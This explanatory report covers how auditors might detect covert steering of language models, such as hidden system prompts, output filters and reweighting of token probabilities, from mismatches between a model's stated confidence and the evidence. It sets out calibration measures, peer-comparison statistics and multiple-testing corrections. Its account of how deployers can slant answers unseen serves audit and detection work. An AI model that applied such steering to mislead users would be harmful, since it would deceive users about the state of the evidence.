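# Detecting deliberate content steering from mismatches between expressed confidence and evidence

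## What is content steering, and why might it show in a model's confidence?

Content steering is a deliberate choice by a developer, a deployer or a state that changes an AI model's answers on a topic. The models here are large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The developer trains the model, and the deployer, which may be a different company, serves it to users. A steering choice can be as broad as leaving a whole class of websites out of the training data, or as narrow as one hidden instruction about one politician. Because users normally see only the answer, it is useful to know whether steering leaves traces there, particularly in how sure the model sounds compared with how good the evidence is.

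A model can be slanted without anyone steering it, because it absorbs the slant of the texts it learns from. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They matched 1.64% of its documents to news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. State media make up an even larger share of web data in some smaller languages, up to 17.8% in Uyghur according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). A model trained on a general crawl of the web will pick up some of these views even if its developer doesn't want it to.

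Waight and colleagues believe this influence has so far been "indirect and unintentional", because the Chinese state was trying to shape the opinions of newspaper readers, not the output of language models. They fear that governments could start publishing text in order to get it into training data, which would be steering. They distinguish this indirect route from direct control of a model, such as the software change that xAI acknowledged had pushed its chatbot Grok towards one political topic. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) draws a similar distinction between bias that reflects a society's patterns and restrictions that a state orders, as China has done through its content rules since 2023.

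### Where steering can enter

An answer is the product of a long chain of machinery, and someone can intervene at almost any link. The following list combines the stages in Camargo (2026), *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, with those in Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*:

- Choice of training data: the developer adds, removes or reweights texts before the model learns from them.
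- Later training on preferred answers: the developer shows the model examples of good replies, or rewards the replies that raters like.
- System prompt: the deployer places hidden instructions ahead of the user's question.
- Retrieval: the deployer decides which outside documents the system looks up and feeds to the model.
- Adjustment while serving: software raises or lowers the probability of certain words as the model writes, or alters its internal signals.
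- Input and output filters: a separate program checks the question or the answer and can substitute an error or a stock reply.

Retrieval should be considered separately from training because, as Klonick and DiResta (2026) point out in *Invisible Source Skew*, the texts a model looks up may differ from those it learned from. A model with balanced training can still give a lopsided answer if its search results are lopsided.

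Adjusting word probabilities is the least familiar of these interventions. In Camargo's formula, let P(w) be the probability that the model assigns to w as the next word. The system instead selects w with a probability proportional to P(w) × exp(λs(w)), where s(w) scores how well the word suits the deployer's message and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose that after "The cause of the accident is" a model gives 60% to "disputed" and 40% to "known". Multiplying the probability of "known" by six gives values of 0.6 and 2.4, which rescale to 20% and 80%. The reply now usually sounds sure, although the facts of the accident and the model's weights (the numbers set in training) are unchanged. Camargo argues that this is feasible but offers no evidence that any major provider does it for political or commercial ends.

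Steering may also be lawful, open and harmless. Most developers train their models to withhold some dangerous or abusive material, and few users object. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a model meant to serve languages more equally, describes how the developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of the training data. They did this because Russian law suppresses one side of certain questions, so unfiltered text would teach the model a single official view. The developers steered the model through their choice of data, but they disclosed that choice, and it may well bring the model closer to the evidence. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) call provider-specific policies "not inherently undesirable", since they can reflect legitimate legal, cultural or organizational constraints.

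Recent US policy relies heavily on disclosure. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order of July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only models that "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". It also forbids developers to deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users prompt those judgments or can readily find out about them. A year later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, extended the idea to the wider market in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Under the proposal, steering a model against consumers' reasonable expectations may count as deception, but truthful statements about the model's aims may prevent that finding. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights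 group, objected that the US Constitution protects developers' choices about outputs as speech, and that language models are not objective representations of truth.

### Confidence and calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence in each answer and gets 80 right, it is well calibrated on that set. If it gets 60 right, it is overconfident, with a confidence gap (mean expressed confidence minus accuracy) of +20 percentage points. If it gets 95 right, it is underconfident, with a gap of −15 points.

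A model can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the questions. If it guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence each time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its answers are useless. A single answer can't establish that a model is miscalibrated, because even a well-calibrated model is wrong about 20% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Anyone who suspects one odd answer has to test the model on many questions about the same topic.

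A model's confidence can be expressed or internal. Expressed confidence is how sure the model sounds, in numbers or in words. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked models for a percentage and, separately, had them choose among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". Internal confidence is how sure the model is by measures that do not depend on its own description. One such measure is the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. Another is agreement among repeated answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, whether worded "Paris" or "It's Paris", the model's confidence is 70%. A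 third measure uses the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read properties such as truth or falsehood from these activations.

An outsider's level of access determines which of these they can use. With black-box access, they can only send questions and read the replies. Some services also return token probabilities, but many return only text. Repeated sampling works even with text alone. Reading activations requires white-box access, meaning the ability to inspect the model's weights and internal computation. In practice, that requires an open model or a cooperative developer.

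In ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for percentages, a model's confidence shows mostly in its wording. Hedging is wording that weakens a claim, such as "may", "some argue" or "it is disputed". A refusal is a reply that declines to answer, whether the model wrote it or a filter inserted it. An omission leaves out a well-known fact without any indication, and is harder to notice because the answer looks complete. Noels and colleagues treat refusals as hard censorship and omissions as soft censorship.

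### Why a rule might leave a trace

A model's confidence may help distinguish answers shaped by evidence from answers shaped by rules. A model that has learned only to predict text should sound about as sure as its evidence allows, because its training penalizes misplaced confidence.

Training penalizes a model for each prediction by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Nakkiran and colleagues consider a model that is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. In the simplified case of two possible answers, its average penalty is −(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3), or about 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the average to about 0.673. Training tends to make simple changes like this one because they reduce the penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no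 rescaling of its confidence in its top answer would reduce the penalty.

Applying this to real models requires two assumptions, which are plausible but only partly proved. Training must not leave easy gains unused, and the model must be able to estimate which answer it will give before it begins to write. The experiments support this quite well. Across more than 650 tests on four sets of questions, nearly all the base models (models with no later training on preferred answers) were well calibrated when they answered directly. When they reasoned step by step first, they were no longer well calibrated on mathematics problems.

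This has two limits. First, most people use chat models, which have had further training. Nakkiran et al. and Sanz-Guerrero et al. both find that this training often leaves a model overconfident on ordinary questions. A confident tone is therefore weak evidence of steering until one knows how the same model sounds on control topics, which are topics of similar difficulty and form where no one suspects steering. Second, a model's evidence is its training text, not the world. If nine in ten documents repeat a falsehood, a model that predicts text well will repeat it too, with high confidence by every measure, internal and expressed.

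A content rule may agree with the evidence, but it doesn't have to. An instruction to describe a product as safe applies equally whether fifty trials support the claim or none do. When the rule and the evidence disagree, we should expect one of three mismatches. The examples are invented.

Content steering can show up as certainty where the evidence is divided. Suppose ten studies have tested whether a sweetener raises blood pressure, and five found that it does and five that it doesn't. The manufacturer's chatbot says there is no link, but when asked about rival sweeteners with equally mixed evidence, it says researchers disagree.

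A steered model may doubt or deny something the evidence has settled. Suppose a dam fails and kills 200 people, and a court, an engineering inquiry and the operator's own report all blame poor maintenance. The model replies that accounts differ and that the cause may never be clear, yet it describes other dam failures without hedging, though they are no better documented.

A model may have been steered if it declines to answer a question it can answer. For example, a model might name the finance ministers of forty countries but decline to discuss the minister of another. If it includes that minister's name when asked who signed a trade treaty, ignorance cannot explain the refusal, though a clumsy safety filter might.

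These mismatches seem most likely when steering is applied after training, such as through a system prompt or a filter, because the model's internal confidence may stay where training left it. Steering through the choice of training data is harder to detect this way because it changes the evidence the model learns from. If the training data left out an inquiry into a dam, for example, the model's vague answers about the dam may match its internal confidence.

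Checking confidence against accuracy doesn't work for pure questions of value. "Did the reform reduce unemployment?" has an answer even if economists are unsure of it, but "Was the reform just?" has no agreed answer, so there is no accuracy to compare confidence with. Misreporting how far people disagree about justice is a checkable error, but a firm opinion about whether the reform was just is not a calibration error. Because these questions have no agreed answer, Arbabi and Kerschbaum compare models instead, measuring how far one model's answers depart from those of peer models, which are models from other providers that receive the same questions.

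### An abnormal answer and an intended one

Tests of confidence, hedging and refusal provide direct evidence about whether a model treats a topic abnormally, but inferring that somebody intended it requires further argument. Arbabi and Kerschbaum state that their method detects relative deviation and does not determine whether a model contains intentional policies. Noels and colleagues use the word "censorship" without requiring that it be deliberate, because intent is often impossible to assess.

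*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark study, tested several models with questions about Taiwan's sovereignty and found a bias of 40 percentage points in a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, more than in any other. The bias was worse in English than in Chinese. Training data alone would probably produce the opposite pattern, because sources from mainland China dominate Chinese-language text. The researchers suggest deliberate training on propaganda for foreign readers as one possible explanation, but they call it speculative and say they cannot definitively rule out others.

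Camargo has a short proof of why more questions of the same kind may not help. By choosing the scores s(w), a deployer can make an unsteered model produce any pattern of answers that a model could produce. But a different model could have learned the same pattern in training, with no adjustment. In the accident example, "known" at 80% might come from a rule or from many one-sided newspaper reports, and an observer who sees only the answers cannot tell which. The proof concerns where in the system a behaviour arises, but this matters for intent because somebody has to write a serving rule, whereas a slant in the data may be accidental. Open weights, token probabilities or published policies can narrow the possibilities considerably.

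Steering can also go undetected. If a company tells its model to call a product safe and the product is safe, the model's answers will match the evidence. Comparing a model with its peers will miss steering if every provider adopts the same rule.

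## How is a mismatch between confidence and evidence measured?

An auditor needs one number for how sure the model is and another for how sure it should be given the evidence. Because ordinary models are rarely well calibrated, the auditor must then check whether the difference on the suspect topic is larger than it would be without steering. Choices at each step can hide a real mismatch or produce a false one.

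### Four ways of reading confidence

The simplest method is for the auditor to add a line to each question asking the model how likely its answer is to be right. This works on any chatbot because it needs only text. For multiple-choice questions, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked for a probability on every option and rescaled the numbers when they did not add up to one. If a model gives three options probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, its confidence in the first becomes 0.9/1.2, or 0.75.

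A model's measured confidence depends heavily on how one asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to five small open models in three formats. The model gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or took a bet in which a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and passing scored zero. Formats that measured the same thing would rank the questions in much the same order, but the rank correlations between these three were only 0.25, 0.13 and −0.07 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation).

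The bet also shows that high confidence ratings were a poor guide to whether the models would choose to answer. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points, so it should answer whenever p is above two-thirds. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on 26.8% of those questions in the bet. These models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. Still, an auditor should choose one wording in advance, use it for every model and topic, and check that a second wording gives a similar result.

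Auditors can also measure expressed confidence from the text alone if they have a way to score the wording. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) had a second language model split each reply into separate claims and score how decisively the reply makes each one, from 0 to 1. For example, "The dam failed in March, possibly because of an earthquake" makes a firm claim about the date and a weak one about the cause. The scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.67 for short answers and 0.68 for longer texts. An earlier scoring prompt reached only 0.21 on the short answers, so auditors need to check their scoring model against human readers before relying on it.

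Human readers also disagree about how much confidence a phrase expresses. One may take "I believe" to mean 60% and another 85%, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scores a statement as a distribution, with an average and a measure of how far readers agree. Models' inconsistent use of hedges is a harder problem. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) estimated the internal confidence behind each hedge for 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For GPT-5, using a hedge's average confidence to predict the confidence behind its later uses gave a typical error of 0.11 within the same set of questions, but 0.26 on a different set. The hedges also covered a narrow range of confidence. "Probably" may therefore mean something different in a medical answer than in a political one, even if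 nobody has steered the model.

Using token probabilities spares the auditor from interpreting wording, but it requires an open model or a service that returns them. On a multiple-choice question, the auditor reads the probabilities of the tokens for the options and rescales them to add up to one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared this number with stated confidence in 30 models and found an average correlation of 0.135 across individual questions. Part of the reason is that models trained to follow instructions, as chat models are, often put nearly all the probability on one option, which leaves little variation to correlate with stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues also warn that token probabilities are often miscalibrated, so a disagreement between the two numbers does not show which one is wrong.

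Free text is more awkward because no single token carries the answer. The probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks as the sentence grows: ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35. A common remedy, which Yeh and colleagues use, is to average the logarithms first:

confidence = exp[(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ]

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of n tokens. This brings the example back to 0.9. It does not remove the effect of phrasing, however. A model may be certain that poor maintenance destroyed a dam and still divide its probability among a dozen ways to say so.

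Repeated sampling gets round this by comparing meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues looked only at the share of the largest group of answers. Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, measures how widely the answers spread over all the groups. In the simple version that *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, pₖ is the share of answers in group k, and

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose an auditor asks a model ten times why a dam failed. Seven answers give poor maintenance as the cause, two an earthquake and one sabotage. The entropy over causes is H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80. H would be 0 if all ten answers gave the same cause, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they gave ten different causes. Entropy over exact wordings would also be about 2.30 if all ten answers gave poor maintenance as the cause but each was worded differently.

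*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups two answers together if a language model judges that each implies the other. Given one right and one wrong answer, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one about 79% of the time, against 69% for a measure based on exact wording. The main version also uses token probabilities, but using only the share of answers in each group worked about as well. Grouping can go wrong, as in one example where answers that gave only a year were separated from answers that gave the full date, so the model appeared uncertain when it wasn't.

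Agreement is probably the most informative of the four signals. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found that it separated right from wrong answers about twice as well as stated confidence, but required roughly ten times as much computation. It has a serious weakness for detecting steering, because if a system prompt dictates an answer, all ten samples may repeat it, which would make the entropy zero. The auditor would then have measured the confidence of the steered system, not what the model would have answered without the instruction. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address models that systematically mislead the user.

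### How the auditor fixes the evidence

Accuracy is easiest to define for checkable facts, such as dates, votes, court rulings and the results of published trials. The auditor marks each answer right or wrong against a key. Michael and colleagues built an unusually precise test from US life tables. The model guesses the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age will die, then states its confidence that the guess is within, say, five years. The tables give the actual probability of this, so the auditor can check the stated confidence of even a single reply.

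Few political or commercial topics have life tables. Scoring against an ordinary answer key is reliable only if the key is correct, up to date and lists every acceptable answer, and if the marking is equally fair on all topics. When Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 automatic marks, 195 were right. In the other five, the grader had rejected correct mathematics answers because of their formatting. Errors like this lower the measured accuracy and make a model look overconfident. The same could happen in an audit if the key for a disputed territory lists only one side's place names.

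For questions without a simple answer key, such as whether a sweetener raises blood pressure, the auditor can use expert consensus, taken from a systematic review, an official assessment or a survey of specialists. This assumes that the experts are independent of whoever might be steering the model and that the model could have learned of their view before its training ended. The share of experts who hold a view is also not the probability that the view is correct. If 70% of economists expect a tariff to raise prices, a model that is 90% confident of a rise is not necessarily 20 points overconfident. It is safer to ask the model about the state of the evidence, for example whether most published trials found an effect, because the auditor can check the answer.

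The third option is to supply the evidence. An auditor might write ten short trial summaries, five reporting harm and five reporting none, and ask the model how sure it is that the product is safe. They then change only the manufacturer's name and ask again. The evidence is the same in both versions, so a consistent difference in confidence must come from the name. Michael and colleagues used a related design. The model rated ready-made answers, about half of them false, so the researchers knew the accuracy before the model replied.

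An auditor who controls the documents has to assume that the model relies on them rather than on what it learned in training, and that it would treat a topic similarly without them. Low confidence may be justified if five invented trials contradict everything in the model's training data about a real company. If a company has a poor reputation in the training data, changing the name in the documents can change the model's confidence even without any steering.

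### The confidence gap and the double comparison

For n questions, let cᵢ be the model's confidence in its answer to question i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence gap is

G = (1/n) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)

which is mean confidence minus accuracy. Calibration studies more often report expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, take the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average these differences. As Michael and colleagues point out, this hides the direction of the error. A model that is 20 points too sure scores the same as one that is 20 points too doubtful, although for steering these are opposite findings.

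The gap between average confidence and accuracy shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident overall, but opposite errors can cancel. Suppose a model is 20 points overconfident on claims that flatter a company and 20 points underconfident on claims that embarrass it. Its gap is zero on an equal mix of the two. Auditors should therefore decide beforehand which answers would favor the suspected beneficiary and calculate the gap separately for each side.

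Control topics show the model's general habits, but the suspect questions may be harder, and models, like people, tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Comparing the target model with peer models accounts for any feature of the questions that affects all models alike. The double comparison uses both control topics and peer models.

To see why it works, suppose that each gap is a sum of separate parts. Let h be a model's general habit and d the effect of a topic on every model, and let s be an extra amount that appears only when the target answers questions on the suspect topic. Then:

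- The target's gap is h(target) + d(suspect) + s on the suspect topic and h(target) + d(control) on the controls. The difference is d(suspect) − d(control) + s.
- The peer's gap is h(peer) + d(suspect) on the suspect topic and h(peer) + d(control) on the controls. The difference is d(suspect) − d(control).

Subtracting the peer's difference from the target's leaves s. As a formula:

D = [G(target, suspect) − G(target, control)] − [G(peer, suspect) − G(peer, control)]

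When there are several peers, the auditor averages their differences and subtracts that average. Economists use the same calculation, called "difference in differences", to estimate the effects of policies.

The derivation assumes that, without steering, moving from the control topics to the suspect topic would change every model's gap by the same amount. This assumption can easily fail. If the target's training data covered the topic less than its peers' data did, the target may make more mistakes without becoming less confident, and D will be positive even though nobody intended it. Confidence also cannot exceed 100%, so a model that is right 95% of the time can be at most 5 percentage points overconfident. Easy control questions therefore limit how large the gap can be.

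D also depends on the choice of peers. The effect of a content rule cancels out if the peers share the rule with the target, and D exaggerates the effect if they lean the other way. Arbabi and Kerschbaum recommend peers that differ from each other in provider, design and training. They use the peers as a reference for how deployed models behave, without assuming that the peers are unbiased.

### A worked example

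Suppose an auditor puts 200 questions on a suspect topic and 200 control questions to a target and one peer. The figures are invented.

| Model and questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, suspect topic | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Target, controls | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Peer, suspect topic | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Peer, controls | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.08 |

The target's gap is 0.30 on the suspect topic and 0.10 on the controls, and the peer's is 0.08 on both. So D = (0.30 − 0.10) − (0.08 − 0.08) = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

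Of the 20 points, 9 come from confidence, because the target's rises by 5 points from the controls to the suspect topic while the peer's falls by 4. The other 11 come from accuracy, which drops by 15 points for the target and 4 for the peer. Steering could cause the target's larger drop in accuracy, but so could ignorance. The target's rise in confidence is harder to attribute to ignorance, since a model that knows less about a topic has no obvious reason to sound surer about it.

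The next question is how much of D could be luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas. An accuracy of a on n questions has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n), and the squared standard errors of independent results add up. If the four cells are independent and one ignores the spread of stated confidence, the standard error of D is

√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.72 × 0.28 + 0.76 × 0.24)/200] ≈ 0.064

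D is about 3.1 times the standard error. If the true value were zero, a result this far from zero in either direction would occur about 0.17% of the time (p = 0.0017). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.075 to 0.325, so the auditor can be fairly sure that there is a difference but not of its size. A fuller calculation would use the spread of cᵢ − yᵢ across questions to account for variation in stated confidence.

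The cells are not independent, because both models answered the same questions and questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends comparing the models question by question. If their scores correlate at 0.5 on both sets, this reduces the standard error to about 0.045. Asking each question several times also reduces noise, but only the part that comes from variation in the model's answers. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its choices are) to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test.

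Related questions increase the standard error. If the 200 questions are 40 facts in five wordings each, and a model that gets one wording right gets all five right, the auditor has only 40 independent questions. The standard error then grows from 0.064 to about 0.14, and a D of 0.20 is no longer convincing. Miller found that on one reading test where many questions share a passage, the proper standard error was about three times the naive one. With several peers, an auditor can fit one statistical model to all the answers, including an adjustment for each group of related questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that this approach treats every group as equally repetitive, and suggests checking the result against Miller's formula.

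*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles different wordings by resampling whole questions, and cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. It also compares two samples of the same model as a safeguard. An auditor could do this by treating a second batch of the target's answers as the peer. The true value of D is then zero, so regular results of 0.20 would mean the procedure is flawed.

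Asking more questions cannot make up for testing few models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared how often four Chinese and four US models refused 58 harmful political requests and 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The difference in refusal rates between the two groups of models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. However, about 17 of the 70 possible ways to label four of the eight models "Chinese" gave a result at least as large (p = 0.243). The estimate also depended on which models were included, and fell to −0.9 points without GPT-4o and Gemini.

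By this standard, the worked example provides little evidence about how the target compares with models in general. With two models, there are only two ways to choose the target, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.5. Reaching 0.05 would take at least 19 peers. Given the standard error of 0.064, the target does differ from this peer, but the peer could be the unusual one.

### Testing many topics

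Auditors rarely know in advance which topic a company or government has steered, so they test many. Suppose they test twenty topics and flag every result with a p-value below 0.05. If nobody has steered anything and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each topic then needs a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5% or less. In the worked example, this raises the minimum significant D from about 0.125 to 0.193, so the result of 0.20 just passes. With 100 topics, the minimum would be about 0.22, and the same result would fail.

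This is strict, and an auditor looking for leads may prefer to tolerate a few false alarms. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged topics that are false alarms. To keep it at 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th one with 0.05 × k/20, and flags every topic up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. Suppose the five smallest of twenty p-values are as follows, and the other fifteen are all above 0.05.

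| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.0017 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.0090 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.0300 | 0.0125 |

The procedure flags four topics. Bonferroni's correction would flag two, and an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would flag five.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied automated searches in which one AI model looks for patterns in another's behaviour. Without the correction, the searches had false discovery rates between 0.4 and 0.95, so in the worst cases nearly all the patterns they reported were false.

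The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee does not hold for every kind of dependence between tests, and the tests in a steering audit usually depend on each other. If all twenty topics share one set of control questions, an unlucky set shifts all the results together. Madras and colleagues instead use e-values, which are scores that average at most 1 when there is no real effect and grow as evidence of an effect builds up. One way to convert a p-value is e = ½ × p^(−½), which turns 0.0017 into about 12. The corresponding procedure controls false discoveries however the tests depend on each other, but it requires much more evidence. Flagging a single topic out of twenty at the 5% level takes an e-value of 400.

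An e-value of 12 is far below that, but e-values from successive rounds of testing can be multiplied. If the auditor repeats the test on fresh questions and gets 12 each time, the product after three rounds is more than 1,700. In the experiments by Madras and colleagues, adding an e-value check brought false discoveries down to around the 10% target, but also lost about 36% of the true discoveries for the same number of queries.

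These corrections work only if the auditor counts every test. Trying four confidence signals on twenty topics counts as 80 tests, even if the write-up mentions only one, and changing the peers or control questions after seeing the results adds more. The auditor can avoid much of this problem by choosing the signal, peers and controls in advance, or by using one batch of questions to find suspicious topics and a new batch to test them.

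## How miscalibrated are models that nobody has steered?

Language models are often miscalibrated on trivia, mathematics and other subjects where nobody has a reason to steer them, and the size of the calibration error varies with the model and the kind of question.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and asked for a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A model that guessed among four options and always stated 25% would score 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question.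 Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Newer models have since replaced most of these. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, so today's best may do better.

Whether a model was overconfident or underconfident also depended on the kind of question. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident when recalling a particular word from a well-known book, but slightly underconfident on questions it had no way of answering, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The best models were underconfident on these too. They stated 25% confidence, as if guessing, but picked the right option far more often than that.

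### Small models and the top of the scale

Many small models state almost the same confidence for everything. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven chat models 524 trivia questions and requested a percentage with each answer. On average, the models stated a confidence of 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers, and the lowest rate for any model was 72.4%. Two models never went below 50%. Five of the seven answered 59 to 76% of the questions correctly. At those accuracies, a model that always states 95% has a confidence gap of 19 to 36 points without any steering.

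This also weakens the double comparison (target against peers, suspect topic against controls). Suppose a model states the same confidence c on every question. Its gap is c − a(suspect) on the suspect topic and c − a(control) on the controls, where a is accuracy. The difference between the two gaps is a(control) − a(suspect), which doesn't depend on c, so the auditor measures only how much harder the suspect questions are for this model. Cacioli rejects a confidence signal outright if more than 95% of answers have confidence on the same side of 50%, and an auditor could apply the same check before calculating any gaps.

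The bunching may occur partly because models express certainty by default. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-4B puzzles about an object hidden in one of three boxes. In 300 of the puzzles, the clues did not determine which box held the object. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these when it answered in a sentence (using "is" instead of "might be"), in 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and in 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

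They then looked for the internal features behind these answers. Certainty came from a broad set of features that were active in all the puzzles, and doubt came from a small dedicated set. Suppressing the 20 most important doubt features reduced correct expressions of doubt from 99% to zero, while suppressing 20 features associated with certainty changed nothing. If other models work this way, a model can sound sure of a disputed claim just because its doubt features didn't activate.

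### What stated confidence tracks

Badly scaled confidence would still be useful if it rose and fell with accuracy. But small models seem to represent the two largely separately. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They trained one probe to predict from a model's activations how often the model would answer a question correctly over repeated attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both worked fairly well. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt did not mention confidence.

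Each probe is a list of weights, one for every number in the activations, so we can picture it as an arrow pointing in the direction in which the predicted quantity increases. The cosine similarity of two arrows u and v is

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposed. Between the accuracy direction and the stated-confidence direction, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so moving the activations along the accuracy direction would barely change the stated-confidence probe's reading. A model can state 90% confidence while its activations contain a good estimate that its answer is wrong.

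Two randomly chosen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal, so this result indicates that the two quantities are unlinked, not that they conflict. They could still be linked, because two readings can rise together across real questions even if their directions are orthogonal. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, about what they found for random sets (79 degrees). Whether the same holds in much larger models is unknown.

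In a second comparison, Miao and Ungar measured the cosine similarity between two differences in average activations, one between high and low confidence and the other between high and low accuracy. The similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem in the same reply. This is a good reason for auditors to ask for confidence in a separate query.

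Stated confidence may mostly reflect how willing a model is to commit to its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Kumaran told each model only afterwards that it could either commit to its answer, which a user would then see, or withdraw it and say "I don't know". Kumaran used a score called AUROC to measure how well confidence predicted whether the model committed and whether its answer was correct. For correctness, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four sets of questions, the AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for commitment than for correctness. For token probabilities in the models that did not reason step by step, the difference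 was only about 0.015.

Part of that 0.16 could be an artefact. If a model commits whenever its confidence passes a threshold, confidence will predict the decision very well even if it reflects only evidence of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the four models that did not reason step by step, the remainder still predicted commitment (a median AUROC of 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). This assumes that token probabilities capture most of the evidence about correctness, which is doubtful for reasoning models because their stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

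A content rule presumably makes a model more willing to commit to the approved answer, so it could well raise stated confidence, which an audit could look for. But anything else that makes a model more willing to commit, including ordinary training to give direct answers, could have the same effect, making the audit's results harder to interpret.

### Reasoning, instruction tuning and language

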